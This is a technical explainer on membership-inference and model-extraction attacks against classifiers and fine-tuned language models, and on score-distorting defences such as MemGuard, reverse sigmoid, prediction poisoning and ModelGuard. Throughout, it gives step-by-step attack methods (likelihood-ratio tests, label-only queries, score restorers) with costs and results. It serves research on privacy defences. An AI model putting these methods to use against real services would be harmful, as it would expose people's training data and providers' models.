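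Large networks can also memorise individual records. They can even learn a dataset with random labels, where there is no pattern to find. Carlini and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers may not be able to remove all memorisation without making a model less accurate on new data.

Being in the training data tends to affect a record's confidence score more when the record is unusual. A clear photograph of a fox resembles many others and might score about 0.999 either way. A photograph of a fox half hidden behind a fence might score 0.998 if it was in the training data and 0.95 if it wasn't.

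### One threshold for every record

The simplest attack flags a record as training data if the score for its correct class exceeds a threshold. As with the top score, a strictly increasing transform of this score does not change the attack's ROC curve.

This attack is much better at ruling records out than at identifying members. Carlini and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with 92% accuracy on new images. Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, slightly worse than guessing, while all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. Easy images get nearly perfect scores whether or not the model trained on them, so a high score is weak evidence of membership. A very low score is strong evidence that the model never trained on the image, because training would probably have raised it.

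### Shadow models

An attacker can learn to tell whether a record was in the training data by training their own models, called shadow models, on similar data. They know which records each shadow model was trained on (its members) and which it wasn't (non-members). In the original version of the attack, they collect the shadow models' confidence vectors for both groups and train another classifier to tell them apart. They then apply this classifier to the confidence vectors from the API.

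If the attacker knows how the provider alters its scores, they can alter the shadow models' scores the same way before training the attack. They don't have to undo the alteration, so this also works for rounding and other changes that have no inverse. The altered scores may carry less information, but the attacker learns to use what remains.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues use shadow models to judge each record separately. To test the half-hidden fox, the attacker trains some models with that photograph and some without it. They record the score each model gives to the correct class, then ask which group the API's score fits better. The steps are:

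1. Convert each score p to its log-odds, φ = ln(p / (1 − p)).
2. Fit a bell curve to the log-odds from the models trained with the photograph, and another to those from the models trained without it.
3. Convert the API's score to log-odds in the same way.
4. Divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. This is the likelihood ratio.
5. Flag the photograph as a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

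In this example, all the bell curves have a standard deviation of 1:

| | Half-hidden fox | Clear fox |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds when trained with the photograph | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Average log-odds when trained without it | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Score from the API | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Log-odds of that score | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 1.0 |

The clear fox has the higher score, so an attack with one threshold for all records would flag it first. But almost any model gives that photograph a similar score, so its ratio is 1.0, which is no evidence either way. The half-hidden fox's score is 11 times as likely if the provider's model trained on it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* reports that adjusting the threshold to each record in this way greatly improves membership inference. At low false-positive rates, Carlini and colleagues found about ten times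 as many members as earlier attacks did.

The attacker uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test based on the same score identifies more members at a given false-positive rate. This guarantee requires the true distributions, and the attacker has only estimates of them.

The attack needs just one number per record. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that the original version used only the score for the correct class. An API that returns only the top score therefore gives an attacker enough information about any record the model classifies correctly. Attackers can improve the attack by also querying shifted or mirrored copies of an image.

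The attack's main drawback is the computing it requires. Carlini and colleagues' version used 256 shadow models. An attacker can save work by training shadow models only on data without the record, then calculating how often such models would give a score at least as high as the API's. For the half-hidden fox, they would do so about 1.1% of the time. The attacker would therefore flag the photograph at a false-positive rate of 5%, but narrowly miss it at 1%. *RMIA*, a later attack, performs better with few shadow models. The two attacks perform about equally well with many, according to *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025).

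### An invertible transform that helps the attacker

The conversion to log-odds is itself an invertible transform, since p = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ)). It adds no information, but it makes the scores much easier to model. A well-trained classifier gives many records scores close to the maximum of 1. Scores of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 are almost indistinguishable on a graph, but their log-odds are 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2. A bell curve has no upper limit, so it fits log-odds much better than scores crowded against 1. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes this kind of conversion as common practice.

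An attacker who knew the exact distributions wouldn't need to convert scores to log-odds. At any given score, the conversion multiplies both probability densities by the same factor, which cancels in the likelihood ratio. The same is true of any other smooth, strictly increasing transform. If the provider squares its scores, an attacker who knows this can square the shadow models' scores too and get the same ratio.

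Temperature scaling works the same way when there are two classes, because it divides every log-odds by T. If the attacker applies the same temperature to the shadow models, the averages and standard deviations of both curves are also divided by T, and the ratio stays the same. With more classes, changing T also changes how much each of the other classes contributes to the correct class's log-odds, so an attack that uses only that value can become stronger or weaker. An attacker with the full confidence vector can undo the temperature first.

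### Temperature scaling as a defence

Two studies from January 2026, largely by the same researchers, tested temperature scaling on language models. In both, the attacker compares a fine-tuned model with the original. If fine-tuning reduced the loss on a text more than on similar texts, the text was probably in the fine-tuning data.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-Tuned Diffusion Language Models*, attacked LLaDA, a model that fills in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Their attack, SAMA, hides between 5% and 50% of the words in a text, and counts how often the fine-tuned model predicts small groups of them better than the original model does. The window-counting attack that Chen and colleagues designed for ordinary language models makes similar comparisons on short stretches of text. These are the results for LLaDA fine-tuned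 on scientific papers, and for Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on textbook-style articles:

| Temperature | LLaDA: AUC | LLaDA: members found at 1% false positives | Pythia: AUC | Pythia: members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.850 | 17.8% | 0.837 | 14.6% |
| 1.1 | 0.842 | 17.5% | 0.831 | 14.5% |
| 1.2 | 0.831 | 16.9% | 0.821 | 14.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.776 | 10.8% | 0.763 | 8.9% |

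Temperatures up to 1.2 made very little difference to the attacks. At 1.5, the attacks found about 40% fewer members, but both papers reject this setting because it makes generated text repetitive and incoherent. Neither reports a measurement of that damage with its attack results. A provider could avoid the damage by generating text at the normal temperature and scaling only the probabilities it reports.

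The attackers in these tests did not undo the scaling. In the LLaDA study, they could see either the logits or the full set of probabilities for each hidden word. An attacker with all the probabilities, given to enough digits, could undo the temperature and restore the original AUC of 0.850. The fall to 0.776 therefore measures how much worse the attack performs when it ignores the temperature.

In the Pythia study, the attacker saw only the loss for each word in the text. Like a top score alone, these losses aren't enough to undo the temperature exactly. But the attacker can often run the original model and could apply the same temperature to it. Chen and colleagues explain the attack's resilience by assuming that scaling affects both models equally, although a provider might scale only its own.

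Temperature scaling changes the probabilities through a deterministic calculation, so an attacker has no noise to average out. Chen and colleagues also describe it as adding controlled randomness, but higher temperatures make the model's choice of words more random, not the probabilities themselves.

### Confidence masking

Other defences change the scores specifically to confuse membership attacks. *MemGuard*, which Jia and colleagues published in 2019, alters the classifier's confidence vectors without changing the classifier itself. The provider trains its own membership classifier to estimate, from a confidence vector, the probability that the input was a training record. For each vector, MemGuard searches for a small change that moves this estimate close to 50% without changing the predicted class. It uses the same idea as adversarial examples, with the attacker's classifier as the target.

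*Purifier* began in 2020 as a method called prediction purification. It passes each confidence vector through a second network that makes the vectors more uniform, so that those of members and non-members look alike. The original method also aims to leave the predicted class unchanged.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* calls this approach confidence masking, because it hides the signal in the scores but barely affects the labels. The developers of such defences had reported that existing attacks did about as well as chance against them. But the attackers in those tests had tuned their methods on shadow models without the defence, so they were looking for the high scores that members normally get, which the defence had removed.

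A label-only attack ignores the confidence scores and uses only the predicted class, so it works equally well with or without a defence that never changes that class. This applies to MemGuard, temperature scaling and the original form of prediction purification. A later version of Purifier also changes some labels, so the argument doesn't cover it.

A third defence, adversarial regularization, trains the classifier and a membership attack against each other, so that the classifier learns to give accurate answers that make the attack less successful. This can change the labels as well as the confidence scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tuned the defence until an attack on the confidence vectors was within 3 percentage points of chance. Label-only attacks still did much better, because the classifier remained considerably more accurate on its training records than on new ones.

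### Membership from labels alone

The simplest label-only attack takes one query. It flags a record as a member if the model classifies it correctly. On equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

The gap attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. If a model labels 99% of its training records and 65% of new records correctly, the attack is right 67% of the time on an equal mix of the two.

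To do better, the attacker measures how far they can change a record before its label changes. For logistic regression, this distance gives the same information as the score. The model's log-odds are w·x + b, and the distance from x to the boundary between the classes is

distance = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖ = ln(s / (1 − s)) / ‖w‖

where s is the score and ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. In the earlier example, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, the length is √5, or 2.24. The input (1, 0) has a score of 0.924 and log-odds of 2.5, so its distance is 1.12. The nearest point on the boundary is (0, 0.5), which is indeed 1.12 away.

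An attacker can use labels at nearby points to measure a record's distance from the decision boundary, then multiply it by ‖w‖ to get the log-odds. They don't need to know ‖w‖ for a threshold attack, since it's the same for every record and dividing by it doesn't change the records' order.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the relationship is only approximate. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected it to hold well enough because networks behave roughly like linear functions close to the data. They tested several ways of measuring how robust a label is:

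- **Walking along the boundary.** The attacker starts from an input with a different label and moves along the boundary towards the record, to find the closest point where the label changes.
- **Adding random noise.** The attacker sends many noisy copies and counts how often the label stays the same. Ye and colleagues used the same relationship to estimate scores for model inversion.
- **Shifting or rotating an image.** This takes only a few queries and works best if the developers used similar altered copies in training.

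The results against MemGuard use the noise method with 10,000 queries per record. All figures are accuracies, with 50% for guessing:

| Dataset | Gap attack | Confidence vectors, no defence | Confidence vectors, MemGuard | Labels only, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (hospital stays) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase (shopping) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
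| Location (places visited) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

This was the strongest possible version of MemGuard, because it could change the confidence vector in any way that kept the predicted class. It reduced the confidence-vector attack to guessing but had no effect on the label-only attack. On the hospital data, the gap attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly, would have been right 73.9% of the time. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore recommend the gap attack as a basic check. If an attack that uses the scores does much worse than the gap attack, the defence has probably disrupted that attack without stopping the leak.

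### The cost of a label-only attack

On images, the boundary attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the best attack on confidence vectors, which would cost about $0.25 at a commercial price of $0.10 per 1,000 queries. Combining boundary distance with shifted images outperformed all other attacks after about 12,500 queries, or $1.25. With fewer than 300 queries, the noise method was the best label-only attack. Even with fewer than 100, label-only attacks could beat the gap attack by 4 percentage points.

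At 2,500 queries per record, testing one person's record would cost $0.25, and testing a million records would cost $250,000. Query limits make large searches harder, but they protect an individual less because the attacker can spread a few thousand queries over several accounts.

### The tested models were heavily overfitted

A model is overfitted if it does much better on its training records than on new ones. Like earlier studies, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained on small datasets, using 1,600 records for Location and 10,000 for each of the others in the table. The more overfitted a model is, the more accurate the gap attack is. Its 73.9% accuracy on the hospital classifier means that the classifier was about 48 percentage points more accurate on its training records than on new ones. On an image task with 100 classes, the difference was 67 points.

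Few companies would sell a model like that. Every kind of attack Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested became weaker as they added training data, and they left larger datasets to future work. They also measured average accuracy, which may not show whether an attack identifies anyone with confidence. Carlini and colleagues listed the performance of label-only attacks at low false-positive rates as an open question. The experiments are good evidence that masking scores doesn't remove an existing leak, but they don't show how large the leak is in a well-trained model.

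Reducing overfitting can make some attacks stronger. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained image classifiers on shifted copies of each picture, a standard way to improve accuracy on new images. Test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the attacks that use confidence vectors and boundary distance became weaker. But the attack that sends shifted copies to the classifier became stronger, because the classifier had learned to recognise those copies.

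### How strong the attacks are on recent models

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested the likelihood-ratio attack on classifiers that developers might deploy. Their attacker could train 256 shadow models but had to choose the threshold from those models, without seeing the provider's training labels. Standard methods of reducing overfitting weakened the attack significantly and improved the classifiers' accuracy. Starting from a model already trained on a large general dataset weakened the attack further.

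They also questioned the usual test with equal numbers of members and non-members. In practice, members are often a small part of the population. In the earlier example, which had equal numbers, a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% meant that about 91% of flagged records were members. At the same rates, that share drops to about 53% if only 10% of all records are members, and to about 9% if 1% are. Choosing the threshold from shadow models can lower the share further, because the actual false-positive rate may be higher than the attacker intended.

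The attack also flagged different records when Jebreel and colleagues repeated it with different random choices in training, so a provider should be wary of using a single run to decide which records need protection. Ranking the records by likelihood ratio gave more consistent results. A simpler warning sign is the ratio of a model's loss on new records to its loss on training records. They found that this ratio closely tracked the attack's success, and a provider can calculate it without training shadow models.

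Fine-tuned language models can leak much more. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 10,000 texts each and ran the window-counting attack on them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 46.7% of members for Llama-3.2-3B (AUC 0.942) and 56.6% for GPT-J-6B (AUC 0.961). On GPT-2, an older and smaller model, it did no better than guessing. Within the Pythia family, its AUC rose from near chance on a model with 160 million parameters to 0.835 on one with 2.8 billion. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading commercial ones, so the exact figures may not carry over.

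The attack also needs the loss for every word of the attacker's text, which some software for running open models provides but many commercial APIs don't. It works best if the attacker has the model from before fine-tuning. Without any comparison model, the AUC on Pythia fell to 0.569. The attack also does worse on short texts, with an AUC of only 0.606 at 64 tokens.

Attacks that try to tell whether a text was in a language model's pretraining data have had limited success. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the datasets, the small number of times a model sees each text, and the difficulty of deciding what counts as a non-member when so many texts overlap. For example, a newspaper article may be absent from the training data while dozens of pages that quote it are present.

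Changing the fine-tuning data worked much better than changing the temperature. A defence called *SOFT* finds the texts that a model memorises most easily and paraphrases part of each, altering about 15% of the data. On Pythia, it reduced the attack's AUC from 0.837 to 0.494, with almost no effect on how well the model predicted text. The attack tested for the original wording, though, and an adaptive attacker could test paraphrases instead.

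## Deterministic changes that merge or distort scores

A provider can destroy information without randomness by giving different clean scores the same served score. The loss depends on how many clean scores share each served score. Suppose an API returns a score with six decimals, which has about a million possible values and can carry up to 20 bits. A formula that merges those values in pairs removes at most one bit, however complicated it is. Rounding to one decimal is simpler but leaves only 11 values, which carry at most 3.5 bits.

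### Reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed a formula that lowers high scores and raises low ones, to mislead anyone who trains a copy on them:

served p_i = a × [p_i − β × (s(γ × ln(p_i / (1 − p_i))) − 1/2)]

Here s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function, β controls the size of the change, γ controls its shape, and a rescales the results to sum to one. With two classes, the changes to the two scores cancel, so a = 1. For β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the formula gives:

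| Clean top score | Served top score |
|---|---|
| 0.780 | 0.749 |
| 0.950 | 0.878 |
| 0.980 | 0.887 |
| 0.993 | 0.878 |
| 0.999 | 0.849 |

The served score rises until the clean score reaches about 0.98, then falls. Clean scores of 0.950 and 0.993 both give a served score of 0.878, so an attacker who sees 0.878 can't tell which one the model computed. Each clean top score below about 0.78 has a unique served score, so the attacker can still recover it exactly.

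Each served score can come from two possible clean scores, so an answer with K classes has up to 2^K combinations. Lee and colleagues argue that trying them all is impractical. But an attacker may not need the exact combination. If the two possible clean scores are 0.950 and 0.993, guessing halfway between them gives an error of only about 0.02.

The formula makes scores harder for honest customers to use. In this example the served score never exceeds 0.89, so a bank that blocks payments above 0.95 would block none. The formula also reorders inputs, so a prediction with a clean score of 0.999 ranks below one with 0.950.

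### Testing reverse sigmoid

Lee and colleagues measured how often a copy chose the same class as the original after 19,200 queries. On CIFAR-10, agreement was 82% without a defence and 40% with reverse sigmoid.

They compared it with several simpler defences, including random noise that preserved the order of the classes within each answer. That noise reduced agreement on CIFAR-10 to 46%, almost as far as reverse sigmoid did. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, it left agreement unchanged at 95%, compared with 70% for reverse sigmoid. The CIFAR-10 result shows that an attacker who trains directly on the served scores can do badly even when the order of the classes is intact. But an attacker who knows about the noise could average it out by repeating queries.

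They also tested four attackers who knew about reverse sigmoid, again on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| Put the same formula at the end of the copy | 10% |
| Train the copy with squared error instead of cross-entropy | 18% |
| Restore the clean scores with a small neural network | 22% |
| Ignore the scores and use only the labels | 78% |

In the first attack, the copy learns to produce clean scores that match the API's answers after the formula is applied to them. The copy did no better than guessing among ten classes. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the shared values, which give the copy the wrong training signal. For example, where the curve slopes downwards, the copy has to lower a clean score to raise the served score.

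The restoring network learned from 16,670 real pairs of clean and served vectors, which an API user would not normally have. It recovered some of the lost information, but a copy trained on the restored scores agreed with the original model less often than one trained directly on the distorted scores. This suggests a weakness in the attack, and later recovery attempts did much better.

The attacker who used only labels nearly matched the 82% agreement possible without a defence, but needed more queries. With clean scores, 4,800 queries would have been enough for the same result. The difference was larger on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where an attacker reached 97% agreement with 300 images and their clean scores, but only 96% with 19,200 images and their labels. This comparison matches the paper's claim that the defence can require up to 64 times more queries.

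The defence's stated aim was to force attackers back to labels. Like MemGuard, it can do no more than that if it leaves the labels unchanged, so 78% is a better measure of its protection than 40%. But on CIFAR-10, reverse sigmoid changed the predicted label for 15% of test images, although accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%.

### Prediction poisoning

In prediction poisoning (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), the provider chooses a different distortion for each answer. When an attacker trains a copy of the classifier, each answer moves the copy's parameters in some direction. The provider searches for a score vector that moves them in a direction as different as possible from the one the clean vector would produce, within a limit on the total distortion and without changing the predicted class.

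The right distortion depends on the attacker's model, which the provider can't see, so the provider calculates the directions on a model of its own with random parameters and hopes they also work against the attacker's model. Tang and colleagues found that this search noticeably delayed each answer, whereas reverse sigmoid and rounding did not.

### Learning to restore the clean scores

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, introduced an attack designed to break defences of this kind. Unlike the restoring network in the 2018 tests, it doesn't require any clean scores from the provider:

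1. The attacker trains several shadow models on similar data and records their clean confidence vectors.
2. They apply the provider's defence to those vectors, which gives them pairs of served and clean vectors.
3. They train a neural network, the restorer, to turn served vectors back into clean ones.
4. They pass the API's answers through the restorer and train the copy on the results.

An attacker who doesn't know which defence the provider uses can first train classifiers to recognise it from the answers. *BESA* (2025) extends the method to encoders, which return a list of features instead of class scores. It trains a restorer for each defence on pairs of protected and clean features from shadow encoders.

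### Averaging the possible clean scores

The restorer is an approximation to the best possible estimate. If several clean scores could have produced the served one, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. This is because the expected squared error of any guess c is

variance of the clean score + (average clean score − c)²

The attacker can't change the first term, and the second is zero when c is the average, which is called the Bayes estimator. In the reverse sigmoid example, a served score of 0.878 means that the clean score was 0.950 or 0.993. If both are equally likely, the best estimate is 0.972. If 0.993 is nine times as likely, the best estimate is 0.989.

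Tang and colleagues turned this into the Bayes Attack. In its ideal form, the attacker lists every possible set of clean vectors with the served vectors each would produce, then averages the entries that match the API's answers. That list would be impossibly long, so they tested a version that treats each answer separately and samples a limited number of clean vectors.

For each of 50,000 queries, Tang and colleagues drew 20 random samples close to the model's true clean vector, which a real attacker does not know. With 256 classes, a clean score of 0.844 would typically give sampled scores within about 0.01 of that value.

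They argue that this is fair because the attacker isn't told which samples belong to which query. But with 256 scores to compare, the entries that match a served vector will often be those drawn around that query's own clean vector. The partial Bayes attack is therefore better evidence of what the served scores contain than of what a real attacker could extract. D-DAE is more realistic because its training pairs come only from the attacker's models.

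### What recovery did to three distortions

Tang and colleagues tested these attacks on the 256-category classifier, which they had trained on the Caltech256 photograph collection. The attacker sent 50,000 photographs from another collection and trained a copy with the same structure as the original. The original was 85.7% accurate, and copies trained on clean scores were 83.0% accurate.

The table gives the accuracy of the copies. ModelGuard-W, one of two defences that Tang and colleagues propose, chooses the distortion that should most increase the copy's error if the attacker does not try to recover the original scores.

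| Defence | No recovery | D-DAE | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9% | 80.8% | 82.8% |
| Prediction poisoning | 66.2% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 51.0% | 80.8% |

Without recovery, reverse sigmoid lowered the copy's accuracy by 6.1 percentage points. D-DAE restored 3.9 of those points, and partial Bayes restored nearly all of them. Merging two scores into one therefore destroyed very little of the information needed for copying.

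ModelGuard-W looked by far the strongest of the three defences until the partial Bayes attack. The adaptive attack D-DAE made the copy worse, so a provider that tested only D-DAE would have concluded that the defence worked. When Tang and colleagues trained the restorer on the partial Bayes samples, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 73.2%. The restorer had evidently been learning from unsuitable examples. A real attacker would have to find better ones without knowing the clean scores, for example by training shadow models that resemble the original more closely.

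### A limit on recovery

No attacker can recover scores precisely if enough different clean scores lead to the same answer. Tang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error. For a single score, it is

expected squared error ≥ exp(2h) / (2πe)

Here h is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the clean score remains after the attacker sees the served score. It uses natural logarithms and can be negative for a continuous quantity.

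The proof starts from the Bayes estimator, whose expected squared error is the remaining variance, σ². Among distributions with variance σ², the normal distribution has the highest entropy, ½ ln(2πeσ²), so the entropy h can't exceed this value. Rearranging gives σ² ≥ exp(2h) / (2πe). No attacker can achieve a lower expected squared error than the Bayes estimator, so the bound applies to every recovery method.

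Suppose that a provider sorts scores into bins of width w and returns only the bin. If every score in a bin is equally likely, then h = ln w, and the limit becomes

w² / (2πe) ≈ 0.059w²

The best estimate is the middle of the bin, which gives an expected squared error of w²/12, or about 0.083w². The limit is lower because it allows for the most favourable distribution, a bell curve rather than a flat one. For bins of width 0.1, the typical error is 0.029, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 0.024.

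As the bins become narrower, ln w falls without limit and the guaranteed error approaches zero. In the extreme case of an invertible transform, the served score determines the clean score exactly, so h is minus infinity and the guaranteed error is zero.

A limit of zero doesn't prove that the attacker can recover the score exactly. In the reverse sigmoid example, the two possible scores are isolated values with no width, so h is again minus infinity and the limit is again zero. Yet if 0.950 and 0.993 are equally likely, the best estimate is always wrong by about 0.02.

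For N answers with C scores each, the full version is

expected total squared error ≥ (NC / 2πe) × exp(2h / NC)

The scores in each vector sum to one, so the others fix the last score. Including it would make h minus infinity for any defence, so the calculation should leave it out. Also, h is the uncertainty about all N answers together. If the attacker sends several slightly different versions of an image, as in Adler's attack on rounded match scores, each answer narrows the range for the others, which the single-bin calculation doesn't cover.

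### Rounding, top-k and label-only answers

Rounding to one decimal turns the fox, dog and cat scores of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 into 0.8, 0.1 and 0.0. This removes much more information than reverse sigmoid does, but with three classes there are still 66 vectors of tenths that sum to one, compared with only three possible labels.

Another option is to return only the k highest scores. With three classes, returning the top two hides nothing, because the third must be 1 − 0.844 − 0.114 = 0.042. With 256 classes, if the top five scores add up to 0.98, the attacker knows only that the other 251 add up to 0.02 and that none of them exceeds the fifth-highest score. This protection disappears if customers can push other classes into the top five, as attackers did with the biases in OpenAI's API.

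Returning only the label merges all score vectors with the same top class. The attacker can still rebuild crude scores by sending altered versions of each image. For example, if two of three versions of a photograph are labeled fox and one is labeled dog, the attacker can train a copy of the classifier on scores of 0.67 and 0.33. Tang and colleagues tried this with three randomly cropped and flipped versions of each image. It raised the copy's accuracy on Caltech256 from 72.5% to 75.8% but took three times as many queries.

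### Merging nearby vectors in a fixed order

ModelGuard-S, the second defence from Tang and colleagues, is a form of quantization. It keeps a list of representative vectors for each predicted class. When the model computes a new clean vector, the API returns the first vector on that class's list that is within a fixed distance of it, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their scores. If there is none, the API adds the clean vector to the end of the list and returns it.

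Suppose that the permitted distance is 0.2 and the list for fox contains two vectors:

1. (0.844, 0.114, 0.042)
2. (0.720, 0.200, 0.080)

A new photograph has a clean vector of (0.760, 0.170, 0.070), which is a distance of 0.168 from the first vector and 0.080 from the second. The API returns the first vector, although the second is closer.

The fixed order ensures that a repeated query always gets the same answer, even as the list grows. If the API always returned the closest vector instead, this photograph would get the first vector until the second joined the list, then the second. An attacker who noticed the change would learn that the clean vector lies where the two vectors' regions overlap. Tang and colleagues measured this leak on Caltech256 by sending the same 50,000 queries twice to a version that returned the closest vector. In the second round, 2,335 answers changed. For those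 queries, averaging the two answers reduced the distance to the clean vector from 0.300 to 0.193.

The method still has a small leak because the API returns a clean vector unchanged whenever it adds that vector to the list. Additions are rare once the list has filled up. In one test, the list grew only slowly after the first 4,000 queries.

### How much the merging helped

This table gives the accuracy of the best copy from any attack that Tang and colleagues tried, with a maximum distance of 1.0 for ModelGuard-S:

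| Dataset | No defence | Rounding to one decimal | Label only | ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (256 kinds of object) | 83.0% | 81.8% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| CUB200 (200 bird species) | 71.3% | 66.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 66.0% | 64.8% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 87.9% | 87.4% | 86.2% | 85.4% |

Rounding did little on three of the four datasets because, as Tang and colleagues explain, it leaves too many distinct vectors. ModelGuard-S and label-only answers had a much larger effect, especially on the bird classifier. On CIFAR-10, no defense helped much, because an attacker can copy a ten-class model well from its labels.

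ModelGuard-S never changes the predicted class, so an attacker can discard its scores and run any label-only attack. The strongest attack on it is therefore at least as good as the label-only result in every row, including the three datasets where ModelGuard-S appears to beat label-only answers. On Caltech256, the attack with altered images reached 75.8% against label-only answers. Tang and colleagues ran this attack on ModelGuard-S's scores, where it reached 74.1%, but not on its labels alone.

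Attackers who lack suitable photographs depend more on scores. In another test on Caltech256, the attacker started with 1,000 images and generated the rest by altering them. The best copy reached 63.2% without a defence, 54.8% with rounding, 43.3% with ModelGuard-S and 32.0% with labels only.

### The cost to customers

A maximum distance of 1.0 lets the top score move by up to 0.5, because the increases and decreases in a vector must balance. A served score of 0.95 could therefore come from a clean score of 0.45, which makes the served score useless for a threshold such as the bank's.

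Tang and colleagues tested one common use of scores, which is to flag images unlike anything in the training data when their top score is low. Label-only answers made this impossible, with an AUC of 0.5, because every answer looks equally certain. With ModelGuard-S, the AUC stayed at 0.8 or more for distances up to 0.75, and in most cases at 0.7 or more for distances up to 1.5. A provider can therefore reduce what the scores reveal with little loss to customers who need only a rough warning, though customers who rely on exact probabilities may get no more from them than from the label alone.

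All these tests concern copying. Labels also leave membership inference possible, as the label-only attacks on MemGuard showed.

### Reversing the attacker's training

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, go further than prediction poisoning and try to reverse the direction in which the copy learns. If p is the clean vector and q is the copy's current vector, training on p changes the logits in proportion to p − q. If the API returns 2q − p instead, the change is proportional to

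(2q − p) − q = q − p

which is exactly the opposite. In the earlier distillation example, p was (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) and q was (0.600, 0.200, 0.200), so the reversed answer is (0.356, 0.286, 0.358). It lowers the copy's fox score and raises the other two, and it also changes the predicted class to cat.

The provider doesn't know q, so it averages the answers of some randomly chosen shadow models. If the result isn't a valid set of probabilities, it returns the valid vector that points in the most similar direction. The API reverses an answer only after a user's queries have covered much of the region where a class's typical examples lie. It distorts unusual inputs by moving them towards the boundary with a different class.

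On CIFAR-10, copies trained directly on the served scores were 10% accurate, no better than guessing. Copies reached 78.2% with D-DAE, 81.2% with labels alone and 84.2% with partial Bayes, compared with 87.4% without the defence. Against the strongest attack, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by about 3 percentage points. It also reduced the provider's accuracy from 92.7% to 90.0%, so honest customers lost almost as much accuracy as the attacker. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence has a limited effect against attackers who restore the scores, but point out that those attackers must pay to train many shadow models.

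### Newer defences and the attackers they faced

*MISLEADER* replaces the original model with three new ones and returns the average of their scores. The provider trains each new model to imitate the original and to make a simulated attacker's copy as inaccurate as possible. On CIFAR-10, the averaged model was 95.5% accurate, compared with 94.9% for the original.

A copy trained on its scores reached 40.7%, compared with 87.4% for the original. A different attack using only labels reached 71.0%, compared with 84.7%. The label-only result is more useful, because an attacker who gets poor results from the scores can switch to labels. *MISLEADER* did not test a restorer, and it leaves attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. Such an attacker wouldn't have to recover the original model's scores, because the new model is just as accurate and a good copy of it would be equally valuable.

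*ADS-C*, published in July 2026, distorts the scores as much as it can without changing the predicted class. The provider keeps a small model that stands in for the attacker's copy and uses it to estimate, for each input, how much raising each class's score would harm the copy. The provider then raises the logits of the classes where this would do the most harm. A limit on the distortion keeps the top logit at least 0.05 ahead of the others, and the API leaves the scores unchanged if the lead is already smaller than that.

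For example, suppose that the fox photograph has logits of 3, 1 and 0 for fox, dog and cat, and the stand-in model gives harm values of 0, 4 and 10. At a strength of 0.295, the logits become 3, 2.18 and 2.95, so the cat logit is exactly 0.05 below the fox logit. The served scores are 0.418, 0.184 and 0.398. Fox is still the predicted class, but cat now ranks above dog.

An attacker who knew the harm values and the strength could subtract the distortion, but the stand-in model is secret and the harm values differ for every input. The limit also merges some scores. With the same harm values, clean logits of 3, 1.4 and 1 would reach the limit at a strength of 0.195 and give the same served scores. The clean fox score could therefore have been 0.844 or 0.748, and even an attacker who knew the harm values couldn't tell which. When the limit doesn't take effect, knowing the harm values would be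 enough to subtract the distortion.

These are the accuracies of the copies in its main experiments:

| Dataset | Trained on clean scores | Trained on served scores | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |

The defence made copies trained on the served scores much worse, but copies trained on labels did as well as copies trained on undefended scores. The original models were so confident that, beyond the label, their scores contained little that a copy could easily use. On CIFAR-10, the median top score was above 0.99999.

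Another experiment in the paper suggests that clean scores help an attacker somewhat more than the table implies. When the API served CIFAR-100 scores at a temperature of 4, with no other change, the copy's accuracy rose by 4.7 points. An attacker with clean scores could apply that temperature themselves and reach about 52%. Forcing them to use labels would lower that accuracy by about 5 points, far less than the 17-point gap between clean and served scores in the table. On CIFAR-10, softening the scores didn't improve the copy's accuracy.

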